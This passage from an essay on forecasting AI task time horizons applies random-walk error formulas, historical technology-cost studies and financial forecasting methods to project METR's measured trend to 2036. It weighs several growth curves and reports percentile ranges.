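$$\text{Var}=\frac{h^2\sigma^2}{T}+h\sigma^2=\sigma^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{T}\right)$$

The $h$ in the last bracket represents future shocks, and $h^2/T$ represents uncertainty about the growth rate. The second term is larger whenever the forecast covers more years than the record, as it does here. The table assumes a yearly shock of one doubling.

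| Forecast horizon | Error from future shocks | Error from the growth rate | Combined standard error | Fixed line, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 doublings | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 years | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 1.0 |

To turn a standard error into a range, the analyst multiplies it by a value from the t-distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the shock size from few observations. About eight yearly changes give seven degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier for an 80% range is 1.415. The shock size here is a guess, which is no more certain than an estimate, so using the same multiplier is sensible. The 80% range is then 1.5 doublings (a factor of 2.8) either way after one year and 6.8 doublings (a factor of 110) either way after ten.

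Measurement error matters mainly for short forecasts. If the starting level has an independent error of 0.9 doublings, about what METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies, the standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.4 doublings at one year but only from 4.8 to 4.9 at ten years.

### A test on 53 technologies

METR's record is too short to test this formula, but older technologies have longer records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested it on the costs of 53 products, including transistors, solar panels, beer and DNA sequencing. About three-quarters of the products were chemicals and metals. For each product, they calculated the average growth rate over six years of data and used it to forecast every later year, up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this, moving the six-year window forward one year at a time, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

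Some products have much steadier costs than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the product's own estimated shock size. They also allowed for the heavy overlap between forecasts by simulating the whole data set many times and checking whether the real errors looked like the simulated ones.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon in about the way the formula predicts. But with independent shocks, the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the actual ones. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by letting part of each shock carry over:

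$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\mu+v_t+\theta v_{t-1}$$

Here $v_t$ is the new shock and $\theta$ is the share of last year's shock that returns this year. The value that best fit the forecast errors was $\theta=0.63$, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between growth in successive years. Estimating $\theta$ directly from the individual products gave only 0.25. Still, the formula worked across 20 forecast horizons with a single value of $\theta$, which fitting one number did not guarantee.

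Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used longer records, up to the 16 years they could test on enough products. This supports using all of METR's data for the 2036 forecast. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than predicted, though few products had records long enough to test this.

The test probably makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it is, because it excludes products that a forecaster could not have known to exclude at the start. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 products and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive.

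Farmer and Lafond's data also help with choosing the shock size. Products that improved faster had larger shocks. Converted to doublings, their fitted line is

$$\sigma \approx 0.03+0.76\,\mu$$

At METR's original growth rate of 1.72 doublings a year, this gives a yearly shock of 1.3 doublings. That extrapolates beyond the data, in which the fastest-improving product, DNA sequencing, improved by only 1.2 doublings a year. The R² of METR's trend line suggested a shock of about 0.7, so one doubling is a reasonable middle value. The table shows how much the choice matters.

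| Yearly shock | Ten-year standard error | 80% range, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 doublings | 3.4 doublings | 27-fold |
| 1 doubling | 4.8 | 110-fold |
| 1.3 doublings | 6.2 | 450-fold |
| 1 doubling, with 63% carried over | 6.3 | 490-fold |

If part of each year's shock carries over into the next, the ten-year range should be wider, but the one-year range hardly changes. A forecaster who ignores the carryover could therefore do well on one-year forecasts for several years without noticing that the ten-year range was too narrow.

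### When the growth rate itself moves

Investors have a similar problem with average returns. Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, challenged the common view that shares become safer the longer an investor holds them. Dividing the variance formula by $h$ gives the variance per year:

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{h}{T}\right)$$

The bracketed term is 1.24 for a 50-year investment based on 206 years of American returns, so not knowing the average return adds about a quarter to the variance per year. For the 2036 forecast, the term is 2.29. An AI forecaster would need 41 years of data to make a ten-year forecast with as little added uncertainty as the investor's 50-year one.

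The paper's full calculation allows expected returns to change over time. Better years for shares then tend to follow bad ones, which reduces long-run risk. But the investor doesn't know exactly what today's expected return is, how it will change, or the parameters that govern its changes. Together, these uncertainties add more risk than the recoveries remove, so the variance per year is at least 1.3 times as high over 50 years as over one.

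AI forecasters face all these uncertainties, since they disagree about the current growth rate and expect it to change. Growth that falls behind the trend may catch up later, but seven years of data cannot show that it usually does.

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, developed intervals for this situation. They forecast the average growth rate over a future period. If growth soon returns to a fixed average after a shock, the interval is

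$$\bar x \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}+\frac{1}{h}}$$

where $\bar x$ is average growth so far, $s$ is the estimated size of the yearly shocks and $t$ is the multiplier from the t-distribution. Multiplying the width by $h$ gives the random-walk range for the level. The interval for average growth therefore gets narrower as the forecast gets longer, while the interval for the level gets wider. A forecaster who reports only the growth rate can make a ten-year forecast look more certain than a one-year forecast.

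Growth may instead stay high or low for a long time. Müller and Watson describe this with a number $d$, which is 0 when shocks to growth fade quickly and 1 when growth follows a random walk. Since the data rarely determine $d$, they average over values from −0.4 to 1, starting with equal weights and adjusting them to fit the data. They also make a wider range, designed to have the stated coverage even under the least favourable pattern of persistence they consider.

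They tested the intervals on daily financial data, using 260 days of data to forecast the average over the next 130 days. The table shows how often the 90% intervals contained the actual average.

| Series | Shocks to the series fade quickly | Average over $d$ | Wider version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Squared share returns | 69% | 84% | 88% |
| Three-month interest rate | 24% | 73% | 85% |

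The simple interval worked for returns, which depend little on their past values, but failed badly for interest rates, which stay high or low for years. AI growth seems more like interest rates, since it sped up in 2024 and has not gone back to its old pace. Even the wider interval was too narrow for interest rates, and those forecasts were only half as long as the record behind them, while the 2036 forecast is 1.3 times as long as its record.

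### Seventeen doublings or thirty-three

The random-walk range assumes a single average growth rate, but the estimated rate depends on the data period, as shown earlier. Ten years of growth comes to about 17 doublings at METR's original rate and 33 at its recent one. That gap of 16 doublings is wider than the random walk's 80% range, which spans 13.5 doublings. An analyst who centers the range on one rate will probably leave out the growth implied by the other.

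Starting from 40 hours, the slower rate leads to about 6 million hours in November 2036, or 2,900 working years, and the faster rate leads to more than 200 million working years. Both are far beyond the 30-hour tasks in METR's earlier suite, and Newsroom America describes the lengths of the tasks added in November as estimates. Even the bottom of the 80% range around the slower rate, about 53,000 hours, is 26 working years. Forecasts at these lengths assume that task length still measures the same thing, as well as that the growth rate continues.

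### From levels to dates

Many people care less about the exact time horizon in 2036 than about when AI will reach some useful level. This makes errors in the level look much smaller. If the time horizon grows by $g$ doublings a year and every measurement is too high by a factor $F$, the forecast date is too early by

$$\Delta t=\frac{\log_2 F}{g}$$

A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so it shifts the forecast date by 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, and by about 12 months if it is 3.6 months.

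The best argument for trusting the trend despite doubts about the measurements is that task times twice as long as they should be move the forecast date by only one doubling time. METR says its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need, because the people it timed lacked the background knowledge that professionals have in their own jobs. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 moves the date by four to eight months.

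Moss makes the same argument about 80% time horizons in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and concludes that even a tenfold overstatement moves the dates by no more than about a year. That is roughly right for the accelerating curves, where the delay is 10 to 14 months, but too low for the straight line, where it is 20 months.

The argument works only if growth stays fast until the time horizon reaches the chosen level. A distant threshold gives errors in the growth rate more time to build up:

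| Threshold | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 3.6 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one working year) | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 250,000 hours (125 working years) | 7.4 years | 3.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 million hours (1,000 working years) | 9.1 years | 4.7 years | 4.4 years |

For one working year, the choice of growth rate matters about as much as a tenfold error in the level, and for 1,000 working years it matters more than twice as much.

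When growth slows, an error in the level matters again. In the earlier example of slower spending on compute, the time horizon doubled only 5.8 times in ten years. At that average pace, a tenfold error in the level shifts the forecast by 5.7 years. Someone who dismissed it in 2026 as a one-year error would have been assuming that fast growth would continue.

If there is a ceiling, an error in the measured level can determine whether the time horizon ever reaches a given threshold. Suppose growth starts at seven months per doubling and levels off at 2,200 hours. The time horizon would pass 2,000 hours after 5.3 years, compared with 3.3 years without a ceiling. If all the measurements were ten times too high, the true ceiling would be 220 hours, and the time horizon would never reach 2,000 hours.

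### Averaging over curves

The analyst can include several growth patterns by weighting each and averaging the probabilities they produce. Averaging the forecasts themselves doesn't work. With a quarter of the weight on the 3.6-month rate, the average would be about 100 billion hours, and that rate alone would determine it.

The mean is misleading even for a single curve. With a standard error of 4.8 doublings, a few very large outcomes raise it to about 245 times the median. Farmer and Lafond forecast the median for a similar reason.

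The choice of candidate curves can determine the average forecast. Moss gives the example of someone who believes in accelerating growth and puts half the weight on each of two accelerating curves. Their average date for reaching a 50% time horizon of 125 years is about March 2030. If the straight line gets half the weight and the two accelerating curves share the rest, the date becomes May 2031. If the S-curve gets any meaningful weight, there is no average date, because that curve almost never reaches 125 years.

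Combining similar methods reduces forecast error less than one might expect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. The errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging the two would have removed little of the error. For AI, forecasts based on a trend over time and a trend over training compute are likely to have similar errors too.

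The weights below are one possible judgement for the 2036 forecast. The long-run rate gets the most weight, for the reasons given alongside the rules for choosing a curve.

| Curve | Weight | Doublings after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate, 7 months | 45% | 1.7 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| Recent rate, 3.6 months | 25% | 3.3 | 10.0 | 33.3 |
| Slower growth in compute | 20% | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
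| Ceiling at 400 hours | 10% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The first two curves also need a chance of a future break. *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks* cites work by Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, who found that possible future breaks greatly increase the long-run uncertainty of share returns. Müller and Watson's simulations suggest a simple way to add them. Each year, with probability $p$, growth shifts permanently by $\delta$ doublings a year, and up and down are equally likely. A shift in the first year affects all $h$ years of growth, while one in the last year affects only one, so the added variance is

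$$p\,\delta^2\,(1^2+2^2+\dots+h^2)=p\,\delta^2\,\frac{h(h+1)(2h+1)}{6}$$

METR's record contains one well-established break in about eight years, which changed growth by roughly one doubling a year. With $p=1/8$ and $\delta=1$, breaks add 0.1 to the variance after one year, 1.8 after three and 48 after ten. Ordinary yearly shocks of one doubling add only 10 after ten years, so future breaks account for about 83% of the variance around each of these curves in 2036.

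Giving equal chances to outcomes above and below the central forecast is also a judgement. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is a reason to lean upward, while limits on spending and electricity are a reason to lean downward.

The ranges below combine the four curves with these breaks, yearly shocks of one doubling, and an error of 0.9 doublings in the starting level. Three simplifications keep the calculation short. The slower-compute curve has no further breaks, because it already represents one. The ceiling curve includes only the error in the starting level. The calculation omits the $h^2/T$ term because the weights already represent uncertainty about the growth rate. It also treats the spread around each curve as a normal distribution, so the results are approximate.

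| Date | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | 40 hours | 150 hours | 660 hours | 1% |
| November 2029 | 140 hours | 1,400 hours | 67,000 hours | 45% |
| November 2036 | 350 hours | 2.5 million hours | 2 trillion hours | 77% |

The low figure for 2027 includes cases in which METR has overestimated today's level. By 2036 the range covers almost 33 doublings, and its upper end, a billion years of work for one person, has no practical meaning. The chance of passing levels that people can picture is more useful. On these assumptions, the chance of passing one working year by 2036 is 77%, and the chance of passing 125 working years is 58%. The median date for passing one working year is around spring 2030.

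The analyst should publish the weights along with the ranges, because the median for 2036 depends heavily on the weights. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the long-run rate to the recent rate raises the median from 2.5 million hours to about 90 million. Moving the same 20 points to slower growth in compute instead lowers it to about 37,000 hours. The chance of passing 2,000 hours changes much less, to 79% in the first case and 69% in the second.
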